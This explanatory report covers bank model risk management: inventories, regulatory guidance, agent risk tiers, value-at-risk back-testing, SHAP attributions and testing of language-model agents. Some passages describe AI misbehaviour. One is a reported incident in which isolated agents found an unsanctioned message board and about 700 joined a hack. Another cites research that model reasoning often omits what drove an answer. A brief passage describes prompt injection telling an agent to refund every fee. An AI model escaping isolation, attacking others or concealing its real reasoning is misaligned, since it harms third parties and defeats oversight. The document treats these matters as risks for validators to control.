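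A complete register can still fail to show aggregate model risk. Suppose the personal loan score, the mortgage loss forecast and the small business score all use the bank's unemployment forecast. A different validator tests each model, and each validator accepts the unemployment forecast without testing it. If the forecast is 4% and unemployment reaches 8%, all three models will underestimate losses in the same year.

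Suppose three models use the same forecast, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of failing badly in any year. All three will fail together in about 1 year in 8,000 (20 × 20 × 20) if their failures are independent, but in 1 year in 20 if every failure comes from the shared forecast. Ranking each model separately doesn't show which case applies.

The unemployment forecast may rank low because it has no loan portfolio of its own. A careful bank would count the portfolios of all the models that use it, here at least $20.4 billion of mortgages and business loans. The bank can do this only if the register records where each model's inputs come from. According to Risk.net's benchmarking, one of the largest US banks has at least 2,500 models, which form about 3.1 million pairs, too many to review one at a time. If staff have recorded the input sources, a computer can list in seconds every model that uses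 a given forecast.

If the bank's chief economist estimates the unemployment figure by judgement and types it into a spreadsheet, the 2011 definition could cover the method because the output is a number. Under the narrower 2026 definition, it is probably not a "complex" quantitative method. The agencies still ask banks to consider reliance on common assumptions and data, so a bank following SR 26-2 has a reason to record the figure as an input, but less reason to give it its own inventory entry, owner and validation date.

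### What to enter for an agent

A bank might use an AI agent to handle complaints about fees. The agent runs on a language model from an outside supplier, follows written instructions (a prompt), uses software tools to look up accounts, and has permission to refund fees of up to $50. The bank could list any of these parts in its model inventory, or the task as a whole.

If the bank registers the underlying model, a single entry may cover both issuing refunds and summarising documents for the loan department, which carry very different risks and need different ranks. Registering the prompt would record important changes, since one new sentence about whom to refund could double the bank's refund costs. But staff may edit a prompt every week, and a register with a new entry for each version would soon be unusable. The tools and permissions determine how much damage the agent can do. If a manager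 raises the refund limit from $50 to $5,000, the risk grows a great deal even though the model and the prompt stay the same. Steptoe notes, in discussing the OCC's framework, that a change in an agent's authority or access can materially alter its risk without any change to the model.

In its framework, the OCC suggests an inventory organised by use case, a unit close to the task. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the inventory would link each use case to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements (what takes over if the system fails). The law firm itself advises banks to treat each agent in a service that a supplier runs for them as a separate use case.

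This is probably the best choice of unit, because harm comes from what an agent does in a particular job. Mayer Brown's list omits the prompt and the model version, and a bank would be wise to add both. Otherwise, a change to either could alter the agent's behavior without showing up in its entry.

The OCC also suggests that banks state an agent's boundaries in testable terms. "Handles fee complaints" is too vague to test, but a reviewer can check an agent's records against "refunds late fees of up to $50, once a year for each customer." If the agent refunds $60, examiners may treat this as a control failure even if the customer had a good case, because the action was outside the approved purpose. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) therefore advises banks to record the scope of an agent's authority as well as its actions.

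When a supplier updates a model that a bank relies on for 40 use cases, 40 entries in the bank's inventory may be out of date at once. The 2011 guidance, now rescinded, called for banks to validate material changes before putting them into use, but a supplier that hosts the model may decide when the change happens. A contract can require advance notice. The bank then needs to know which entries the notice affects, so the inventory has to be searchable by model as well as by task. Searching by model would also show the bank how much depends on a single supplier.

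Agents that create other agents are harder still to register. The complaints agent might start a second agent to search a customer's records and a third to draft a reply, and both might finish within a minute, before anyone could write an entry for each. The bank could instead register the first agent, cap how many agents it may create, and prevent it from giving them wider permissions than its own. The first agent's owner would then be responsible for all of them. However, the entry would cover every agent the first one might create, and a validator cannot test all of those in advance.

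### The OCC's four tiers

SR 26-2 offers no method for ranking agents, because the agencies left them out. The OCC's examiner framework of November 2026 suggests that a bank's ranking may depend on the potential consequences of a failure, on how much agency the bank has transferred to the system, and on how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. The OCC sets out four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce:

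| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact on customers or finances | Autonomous payment agent; real-time credit decisions; release of fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in decisions; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted loan underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
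| 3, moderate | Supports decisions, and a person must approve; reversible; little sensitive data | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos |
| 4, low | No direct action; no access to customer or financial data; people fully control it | Internal productivity tools; general questions from employees |

In Tier 2, a person watches the system and can step in, which the OCC calls "human-on-the-loop". In Tier 3, a person approves each output before anyone uses it ("human-in-the-loop").

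Steptoe lists seven factors for assigning tiers: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its impact on customers or finances, and the system's autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and origin. No scoring formula is required, and the OCC does not set fixed controls for each tier.

The OCC's contrast between a simple rules-based agent and a drafting tool shows how far its framework departs from SR 26-2. Suppose the agent pays any invoice that matches an order. SR 26-2 excludes it both because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent. Under the OCC's framework, it could be in Tier 1, well above the drafting tool. A bank that followed only SR 26-2 could therefore leave the more dangerous of the two out of its model inventory.

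The OCC puts general code assistance in Tier 4 but moves a coding assistant to Tier 2 when it helps to change the bank's internal code or access to its data. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify such a tool by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, regardless of its label.

The tiers leave some cases out. An agent that independently refunds $20 fees acts directly, so it does not belong in Tier 3 or Tier 4, but the impact of each refund is too small for Tier 1 or Tier 2. If it makes 10,000 mistaken refunds in a day, the bank loses $200,000. To account for that loss, an examiner would have to judge impact by the agent's total activity, and the profiles do not specify whether to do so.

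A bank can also lower an agent's tier by having a person approve its actions. This reduces risk if the person has time to think about each one. A reviewer who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour day has an average of 48 seconds for each, and the OCC warns that high volumes may undermine this kind of oversight. The lower tier is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that reviewers sometimes reject the agent's proposals.

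### Risk between the entries

The tiers rank one use case at a time. The OCC says its framework may help show how risk passes from one part of a bank to another, but that the framework does not imply that banks must aggregate their risk from AI. Ordinary models affect one another through data and assumptions that a bank can list in advance, while agents may also communicate in ways that nobody planned.

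This happened at the AI developer OpenAI in the summer of 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack over several days against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

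The incident involved a developer's agents, so it is little evidence of how often a bank's agents would do anything similar. But it does show a limit of any register. Even if each of the 1,200 agents had an accurate entry listing its task, its permissions and its isolation from the others, a reviewer reading the entries one by one would have found no sign of a joint attack.

A bank can reduce the problem by recording which agents share a mailbox, folder or database, much as it records which models share a forecast. But this record covers only the connections the bank knows about. To find others, such as a message board that nobody approved, the bank has to monitor its agents while they run and make somebody responsible for watching them as a group.

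## How a model is validated

The invented inventory entry for the personal loan score dates its last validation to February 2026. SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies rescinded two months later, divided validation into three elements. Validators examine a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense for its purpose. Through ongoing monitoring, they check that the bank runs the model correctly and that it still suits the bank's customers and markets. In outcomes analysis, they compare the model's output with what then happened. SR 26-2 keeps all three elements but covers them in much less detail, so SR 11-7 still describes the work better.

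### Before first use

A validator begins with the developers' records. Suppose the developers fitted the loan score to 40,000 loans from four good years and chose ten factors, including income, debts and missed payments. Under the 2011 text, they had to document the evidence for these choices, and the validator ran further tests where necessary.

The repayment records come from good economic years, which is a weakness because they cannot show how similar people would repay in a recession. The developers may also have lacked some facts and used proxies, such as years at the same address in place of job security. The regulators wanted developers to identify and justify any proxy. The validator then has to judge whether people who rarely move home keep their jobs longer.

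Some assumptions are hidden in the formula. If the score deducts the same number of points for every $10,000 of debt, it treats that debt as equally risky for someone earning $30,000 and someone earning $300,000. The validator can build a second version that uses the ratio of debt to income and see which predicts past defaults better.

In a sensitivity test, the validator changes the inputs a little and checks that the output moves by a sensible amount. These are invented results for one applicant:

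| Change to the inputs | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Income $1,000 lower | 2.1% |
| One more missed payment | 3.0% |
| Unemployment forecast one point higher | 2.4% |
| One more missed payment and higher unemployment | 9.0% |

Each change looks reasonable on its own. The missed payment adds 1.0 percentage point and the unemployment forecast adds 0.4, so together they might produce an estimate of about 3.4%. An estimate of 9.0% means the factors interact strongly in the model, and the validator needs to find out whether real borrowers behave this way. If only 12 of the 40,000 loans combine both factors, there is almost no evidence for the 9.0% estimate.

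Validators also test the model with extreme inputs. If the score barely changes when the unemployment forecast rises from 8% to 15%, users can't rely on it in a deep recession, and they should know at what point it stops being reliable.

In 2011 the regulators said that a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until it had resolved them. They said the bank should reject a model if its faults were too severe to fix. The loan score might pass on the condition that the bank uses it only for salaried applicants and does not rely on it when forecast unemployment exceeds 8%.

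### Once the bank uses the model

A sound formula can produce bad scores if its data or code is faulty. Suppose the credit bureau changes its file so that it shows zero missed payments when the number is unknown. Applicants with no history would then be scored as if they had a perfect one. Process verification is meant to catch such faults. Staff check that the data are still accurate and complete, that only approved people can change the code, and that the bank logs every change. The regulators considered spreadsheets and other tools that users build themselves particularly prone to error.

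Benchmarking compares the model's estimate with another, such as the credit bureau's own score. If the bank's score puts an applicant's chance of default at 2% and the bureau's puts it at 3.5%, the validator should find out why. The bank's score may still be right, since the two use different data and methods. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because two scores based on the same years of low defaults can both understate the risk. The regulators warned banks against taking false comfort from a close match.

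Loan officers sometimes override a score by ignoring, altering or reversing it. Suppose the score rejects 2,000 applicants in a year and officers lend to 200 of them anyway. Based on the score, 8% of those 200, or 16, would be expected to default, but only four do. The officers probably know something that the score leaves out, perhaps that an applicant missed payments while in hospital. Under the rescinded guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, were often a sign that the model needed revision.

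Overrides provide one-sided evidence. When an officer turns away someone the score accepted, the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. The regulators observed that users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An officer with a sales target will query rejections and leave approvals alone. A low override rate could mean that the score is good, or that officers now accept it without thinking.

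The 2011 text also called for a review of every model at least once a year. The review could confirm the earlier validation or lead to more tests. The regulators considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval as well.

### When outcomes differ from forecasts

A score can rank borrowers correctly and still be wrong about how many will default. Suppose the bank sorts its borrowers into three groups with estimated default rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, and the actual rates are 2%, 4% and 8%. The ranking is correct, so the bank is choosing the right applicants, but it is charging all of them too little. A test of ranking alone would miss this error, which is one reason the regulators asked for a range of tests.

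The validator also has to rule out chance. If a bank makes 100 loans, each with a 2% chance of default, four or more will default about 14% of the time even if the score is exactly right. Among 10,000 such loans, the number of defaults typically differs from the expected 200 by about 14, so 400 defaults would be strong evidence against the score. This calculation assumes that borrowers default independently, which can fail in a recession, when thousands may lose their jobs at once.

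A proper back-test uses data from a period that was not used to build the model. Developers usually set aside some of their original data for testing, but the regulators did not accept this as a substitute. Data set aside from the same four good years would not contain a recession either. The test period also has to be as long as the forecast period, so it takes a year to check an estimate of default within 12 months. In the meantime, the regulators wanted banks to track early signs, which might include customers missing their first payment.

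If the ranking is right but the rates are too low, the bank can recalibrate the score, here by doubling every estimate. If the ranking is wrong too, developers probably have to rebuild the score. In the meantime, the bank can use it only for small loans or add a safety margin to its estimates. In 2011 the regulators were wary of such margins because an extreme value taken from a badly estimated range may not be cautious. They wanted banks to define and measure any caution they claimed.

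Before replacing the old score with the revised one, the bank can test both against the same outcomes. If the revised score does no better, it needs more work.

### The arithmetic of value-at-risk

The best-known back-test comes from trading. Each evening, a bank estimates how much it could lose the next day on the shares, bonds and other positions it holds. If its 99% value-at-risk is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on only 1 trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

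A year has about 250 trading days, so a correct model should produce about 2.5 exceptions (250 × 0.01). The number will vary by luck, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of each possible count. The chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. A single exception could fall on any of the 250 days, so the chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99²⁴⁹, or 20.5%. For any number of exceptions *k*, the formula is:

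P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

Here C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The formula gives 25.7% for two exceptions, 21.5% for three and 13.4% for four. The chances for zero to four add up to 89.2%, so a correct model will show five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years and ten or more in about 0.03%.

Now suppose the model is wrong, and the bank's losses exceed the estimate on 2 days in 100. The model's true coverage is then 98%, and the expected number of exceptions is five. With 0.02 and 0.98 in the formula, the chances of zero to four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, which add up to 43.9%. In almost half of all years, the faulty model will have four or fewer exceptions, which would also be normal for a correct model.

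### The Basel zones

The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold against losses. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts models into three zones by their number of exceptions in a year. Green (zero to four) does not by itself raise concern about the model, yellow (five to nine) is inconclusive, and red (ten or more) almost certainly indicates a fault. The table uses probabilities from *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of the Committee's current framework, to show how likely models of different quality are to fall in each zone.

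| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The Committee rejected a single pass mark because no number of exceptions would clear nearly all correct models and also catch nearly all faulty ones. The yellow zone begins at five exceptions, the lowest count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance (95.88%) of producing that many or fewer. A correct model has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone, rather than less than 5%, because the 95.88% includes years with exactly five exceptions, which are already yellow.

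If daily results follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), a bank whose correct value-at-risk at 99% coverage is $10 million would report only about $8.1 million using a model with 97% coverage. Real markets produce extreme losses more often than the bell curve implies, so the shortfall could be larger.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank calculated its capital requirement by multiplying its measure of market risk by at least three. A bank with a measure of $100 million needed $300 million of capital in the green zone. Five exceptions raised the requirement to $340 million, nine to $385 million and ten to $400 million. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, calls the middle zone amber and uses multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00, so the requirement in the red zone is still a third higher than in the green.

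Under the Committee's 1996 framework, a bank in the yellow zone had to show why it should not hold more capital. Supervisors were to consider the cause of each exception. They were to be strictest about basic faults, such as incorrectly reported positions at an overseas office, and more lenient about an unexpected burst of market turbulence. In the red zone, the increase in capital was to be automatic in all but the most extraordinary circumstances.

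JP Morgan received this kind of penalty in 2025, when the Federal Reserve raised its multiplier to 3.5 after a third successive cluster of exceptions, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m in VaR breaches*. That multiplier corresponds to six exceptions on the 1996 scale. In the latest quarter, the bank had lost a combined $188 million on two exception days, yet its trading revenue averaged $139 million a day. Good profits are therefore weak evidence that a risk model is accurate. People familiar with the bank played down the penalty, noting that the rules set it automatically.

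US banks recorded 34 exceptions in the second quarter of 2025, the most since the 207 of early 2020, when the pandemic struck, according to Risk.net's *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Bankers blamed the market turbulence that followed new US tariffs. Their explanation has some merit, because the binomial calculation assumes that an exception one day does not make one the next day more likely, but a market shock can cause several in a row. Regulators largely disregarded the 207 exceptions in 2020 because of the emergency. That was reasonable if the models were sound and the markets had changed, although banks also need their risk models to work during such periods.

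### What a back-test needs

Value-at-risk suits back-testing unusually well because the bank makes about 250 forecasts a year and learns each result the next day. A forecast of the worst annual loss in 100 years would produce only one result a year, and if the forecast were correct, losses would exceed it on average once a century.

More data would make the test more accurate. Over four years, or 1,000 trading days, a correct model should produce about 10 exceptions and a 98% model about 20. If supervisors intervened at 15, they would wrongly suspect the correct model about 8% of the time and miss the faulty one about 10% of the time, compared with 43.9% over one year. But they would have to wait four years, and the bank would have to keep the same model throughout. If it replaced the model halfway through, the exceptions would be split between two models, and there might be too few to judge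 either.

Exceptions also drop out of the count after 250 trading days. Risk.net reports in *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* that Deutsche Bank's count had reached four, the top of the green zone, by the end of June 2025. One more would have put the bank in the amber zone, but one of the four dated from August 2024 and was due to drop out within weeks.

The forecast and the outcome must also measure the same thing. Banks calculate value-at-risk as if they will hold their end-of-day positions unchanged through the next day, but their traders keep buying and selling. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to count exceptions twice, once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had without that trading, and the higher count applies. Banks must leave fees out of both sets of results, because steady fee income could hide trading losses.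 A day on which the bank cannot calculate the figures counts as an exception, so missing data cannot lower the bank's count.

Because exceptions are rare, most days provide little information about the model. The Committee adds a second test, which compares each trading desk's profits and losses in the risk model with those from the bank's own pricing systems on all 250 days. A desk passes comfortably if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and their distributions are close. A desk must use a standard formula for its capital instead of the bank's model if the correlation is below 0.70 or if the desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level.

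Finally, a back-test needs a stated quantity to compare with results, such as "losses will exceed $10 million on 1 day in 100," rather than a vague claim such as "trading risk is moderate." Even a precise quantity can be hard to test. Newer Basel standards base capital on expected shortfall, roughly the average loss on the worst days, because it reflects how bad those days are. Methods for testing it often depend on restrictive assumptions or work only for a fixed number of observations, according to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), which develops an alternative. The current Basel back-test still counts value-at-risk exceptions, so a loss of $11 million and a loss of $100 million each count once against a $10 million estimate.

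### What changed in April 2026

The Basel zones are part of capital rules, so they do not depend on SR 11-7 or its replacement. Each bank can now largely decide how to design the rest of a validation. The table compares SR 11-7 with its replacement.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011, rescinded) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat checks | Review of each model at least yearly; full validation at a fixed interval | Timing and frequency vary; no interval |
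| Conceptual soundness | Documented support for the theory; comparison with alternatives | Theory may matter for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical" for others |
| Sensitivity tests | Small changes, combined changes and extreme values | No mention |
| Data and code checks | Detailed, with a log of changes | Data quality and relevance only |
| Overrides | Analyse the reasons and results | No mention |
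| Outcomes analysis | Back-testing, early signs and parallel tests of old and new versions | Back-testing is one option among several |
| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, with compensating controls | Also for an urgent business need, with appropriate controls |
| Serious faults | No use, very tight constraints or rejection | Adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment "may be warranted" |

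The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the old guidance led banks to invest heavily in periodic validation cycles. Without a yearly review, validators can spend less time reapproving minor models that have not changed and more on the few that could do serious damage. But a fixed review date requires somebody to examine a model even when nothing seems wrong, which is when a bank is most likely to miss a gradual change in its customers. Monitoring could reveal the change, but the agencies now let each bank decide how often to monitor.

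Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept these measures, and so allow for models whose theory nobody can usefully assess, including some machine-learning models. Benchmarking is a weaker substitute if the benchmark shares the model's data or assumptions. The agencies did not repeat the 2011 warning about false comfort, which would be useful here.

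The 2011 text already allowed some use before validation, for example when a bank had too little data to test a new product, and the 2026 text adds urgency as a reason. A bank might well need a new loss forecast within days if a pandemic closed its customers' businesses. But the managers who want the model usually decide what is urgent, whereas a validator can check whether data are missing. The agencies suggest limits on use or closer monitoring in such cases, but set no deadline for finishing validation.

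## Validating models whose workings cannot be followed

The validator of the personal loan score could question its ten factors one by one. If the bank replaces that score with a machine-learning model that combines 300 inputs, she can still run many of her tests, but she can't judge whether the design makes sense. A model can also be opaque to the bank because the supplier keeps the code and data secret, or because someone changes it after the tests. Each of these causes of opacity undermines a different part of validation.

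| Source of opacity | What validation loses | What a bank can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity: a large model learned its own rules from data | Conceptual soundness, since nobody can assess the reasons behind the design | Attribution methods, challenger models, sets of test cases |
| Secrecy: a supplier withholds code, data or methods | Conceptual soundness, and checks on the code and the development data | Sensitivity tests from outside, benchmarking, an outside validator |
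| Change: someone alters the system after testing | The link between the test results and the system now in use | Notice of changes, new tests for each version, continuous monitoring |

A language model that a bank rents from a supplier usually has all three problems. Mayer Brown's *Supervisory Expectations For Artificial Intelligence Outlined By US OCC* (2022) reports that in May 2022 an OCC official, Kevin Greenfield, told Congress that a bank may be unable to apply model risk management to an AI process it cannot explain. By April 2026 the agencies had relaxed their position, at least on AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and accepted interpretability measures or benchmarking where a review of the theory is impractical. Whether they were right to do so depends on how well these methods substitute for that review.

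### Testing a supplier's model from outside

A bank that buys a credit score may receive a manual and a way to submit applications, but no code. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies still call it sound practice to understand the conceptual soundness, design and development data of a supplier's model, but they acknowledge that the bank may not receive the material it needs to do so. In the more practical 2011 text, since rescinded, the regulators said that a bank without full access to the code might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. They also wanted suppliers to provide test results and point out where the product might not work.

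A validator can run sensitivity tests without seeing the model's code. She can submit the same invented applicant 50 times, each time with a different income, and plot the estimated chance of default. If it falls until income reaches $80,000 and then rises, she has found something odd. However, she will find a fault only if she varies the inputs that cause it. Twenty inputs that can each be high or low have 1,048,576 combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at one per second.

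Back-testing is harder without the supplier's data, because a bank that doesn't know what the developers used can't confirm that its test data is new to the model. The problem is worse for language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of published text. Suppose a bank tests a 2026 model by asking it which of 200 companies would fail in 2023. The model's training text may include news reports of the failures, so a good result could come from those reports and not show how well the model would forecast failures in 2027. A safer test uses companies whose fate nobody knows yet, but the bank then has to wait for the results.

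The agencies accept validation by outside parties, who may see more of a model than the bank can. A supplier that would refuse to show its code to hundreds of customers might show it to one firm under a confidentiality agreement. The bank would then be relying on a report about a model it cannot examine, as its directors already do. National Law Review suggests that banks negotiate audit rights in their AI contracts. A large bank may well get them, but a small customer of a large AI developer has little bargaining power.

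### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution, a common substitute for reviewing a complex model's design, divides the model's output among its inputs. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) does this with a game theory formula for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. It measures how much each input contributes to the difference between an applicant's score and a reference, such as the average applicant's score. In one case from *The explanation dialogues* (2025), an expert study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, the average score for "good credit" was 0.7 and a refused applicant scored 0.32. SHAP divided the 0.38 gap among the facts about that applicant.

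In the sensitivity test of the personal loan score, for example, one more missed payment raised the estimated chance of default from 2.0% to 3.0%, a higher unemployment forecast raised it to 2.4%, and both together raised it to 9.0%. If the original applicant is the reference, SHAP has to divide the combined increase of 7.0 percentage points between the two inputs, and the contribution of each depends on which one changes first.

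| Order of the changes | Missed payment adds | Unemployment forecast adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Unemployment forecast first | 6.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 7.0. For a model with *n* inputs, the value for input *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the rest take the reference's. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the inputs in *S*, and no others, change before *i*. A model with ten inputs has 1,024 combinations to score and one with 30 has more than a billion, so software for larger models uses shortcuts or estimates.

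In this example the Shapley values hide the interaction between the two inputs, which is what the validator most needs to know about. Separately, the inputs add only 1.4 points in total. The other 5.6 points appear only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally. A validator who saw only 3.8 and 3.2 would think that each input matters a good deal by itself, and might never ask whether the 9.0% estimate rests on a handful of past loans.

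The choice of reference can change the answer. If the bank compares the applicant with someone facing the same high unemployment forecast, the reference scores 2.4%, the gap is 6.6 points, and the missed payment accounts for all of it. Both sets of figures add up exactly, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that this does not show that the bank chose an appropriate reference.

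The same paper groups related fields, which avoids some impossible combinations but can leave the reason for a refusal vague. If the credit card group counts against an applicant, she still doesn't know whether she has used too much of her limit, owes too much, or has too low a limit. The method also doesn't check whether combinations across groups are plausible. It may score an applicant with her own income of $20,000 and the reference's $900,000 mortgage. The model probably learned nothing about such people, but its scores for them still affect the result.

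Attributions may also change when the model changes. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card defaults in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks, but those in the middle often moved a lot. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the models, which can rely on different variables, and the study used only one dataset. A customer refused credit could still fairly complain if the bank refitted its model and gave her different reasons for the same decision.

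The official interpretation of the rules on adverse action notices requires US lenders to give reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains. Lenders also may not omit a principal reason. To show that it complies, a bank needs to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, but the available criteria can give conflicting results.

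Attributions can still expose a bad model. If postcode contributes more than income to most refusals, the validator has good grounds to object. A sensible-looking list of contributions is much weaker evidence that a model is sound. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) describes how SHAP explains a model through a second, simpler one that imitates it for a single applicant. The next applicant may need a different explanation.

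### Building a competitor

A challenger model does the same job as the model in use, preferably by a simpler method, so that the bank can compare their results. Suppose the bank loses $20 million a year on $400 million of loans made using the opaque small business score, and would have lost $20.5 million using a ten-factor challenger. The opaque model then saves the bank $500,000 a year. A director can decide whether that saving justifies using a model that nobody can follow, even without knowing how either model works.

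The $20.5 million is only an estimate, since the bank has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. The applicants on whom the models disagree are more informative. If the opaque score accepts 40 firms that the challenger rejects, a lending officer can read those 40 files and may find a reason, good or bad, that is not explicit in either model.

No simple formula can draft replies to complaints, so a bank that wants a challenger for a language model has to use another supplier's model or its own staff. Two language models may share much of their training text and make the same mistakes, so staff are probably the better comparison. If experienced employees misstate a fee in 3% of their replies, a model that does so in 2% may be an improvement, even though nobody can say why it makes those errors.

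### Reasons that a language model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that recommends refusing a loan might write that the applicant has unstable income and high debts. A validator could check these reasons against the bank's lending policy, much as they would check a loan officer's notes. This comparison is useful only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the recommendation.

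In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint about the answer added. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mentioned it 39% of the time. In most cases, the reasoning left out something that had evidently affected the answer.

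Those models date from early 2025 and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to a loan recommendation in 2026. But newer models are not necessarily easier to check. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A bank may find monitoring it even harder than OpenAI does, because a supplier can choose to show its customers only a summary of the reasoning.

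A validator can run a similar experiment on the bank's own system. She changes only the postcode in 200 loan applications, and the recommendation changes in 30 of them. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, she also reruns the original applications, and 10 recommendations change. The postcode therefore probably accounts for about 20 changes, or 10% of the applications. If the written reasoning never mentions postcodes, she has shown that it is incomplete and that an adverse action notice repeating it could be inaccurate. The experiment is better evidence of what affects the recommendations than the written reasoning is, but like other sensitivity tests, it can detect only the factors she thinks to change.

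### Test cases and error rates

The AI agent that handles fee complaints produces text and refunds, so it has no forecast to back-test. The bank can instead collect 500 past complaints, have experienced staff agree on the right outcome for each, and count how often the agent reaches a different one. If it makes 10 errors, the measured error rate is 2%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with that result, is about 1.0% to 3.6%. If the bank handles 100,000 complaints a year, it should expect between 1,000 and 3,600 errors. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many test cases.

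A test that finds no errors can also mislead. An agent with a true error rate of 0.6% would make no mistakes in 500 cases about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if *n* tests produce no errors, the bank can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that an agent sends fewer than 1 payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, the bank would need about 30,000 tests without an error. This is a strong reason to limit what an agent that moves large sums can pay, whatever its test results.

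The interval is valid only if the test cases resemble the complaints the agent will receive. Past complaints may resemble future ones reasonably well until the bank introduces a new fee. They do not represent messages from attackers, who may try thousands until one works. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text the agent reads, such as a line in an email telling it to refund every fee. If 1 message in 1 million has this effect, a determined attacker may find it even though a random test will almost certainly miss it.

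The OCC's November 2026 framework includes adversarial and red-team testing, in which testers play the part of attackers, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Each successful attack on an AI agent reveals a fault for the bank to fix. If no attack succeeds, nobody can infer an error rate from that result, because the attacks are not a random sample.

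The bank also needs a way to grade the agent's replies. The OCC's list includes "LLM-as-a-judge" testing, in which another language model grades them. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, and the judge fails 80% of the bad replies and 3% of the good ones, the measured error rate will be about 4.5%, and roughly two in three of the failed replies will be fine. The bank can correct for this if its staff grade a sample of the same replies, so it still needs some human graders.

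The bank has to test the whole agent as well as the language model inside it. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that the scaffolding around a language model (the instructions, tools and code that turn it into an agent) changes how well it complies with banking conduct rules, even when the model stays the same. The size of the effect differs between models. A bank may therefore learn little about its own agent from a supplier's tests of the bare model, and two banks that use the same model need separate tests.

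Errors can also build up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time. The American Banker opinion article makes a similar point about business processes in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Testing each agent separately would miss errors that arise only when one agent misreads another's output, so validators need to test the whole process.

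### Outputs that vary

A credit-scoring model gives the same applicant the same estimate every time. *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that an agent, by contrast, may take different actions in response to identical prompts. This is partly because language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which developers can reduce with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which in principle should make its output repeatable.

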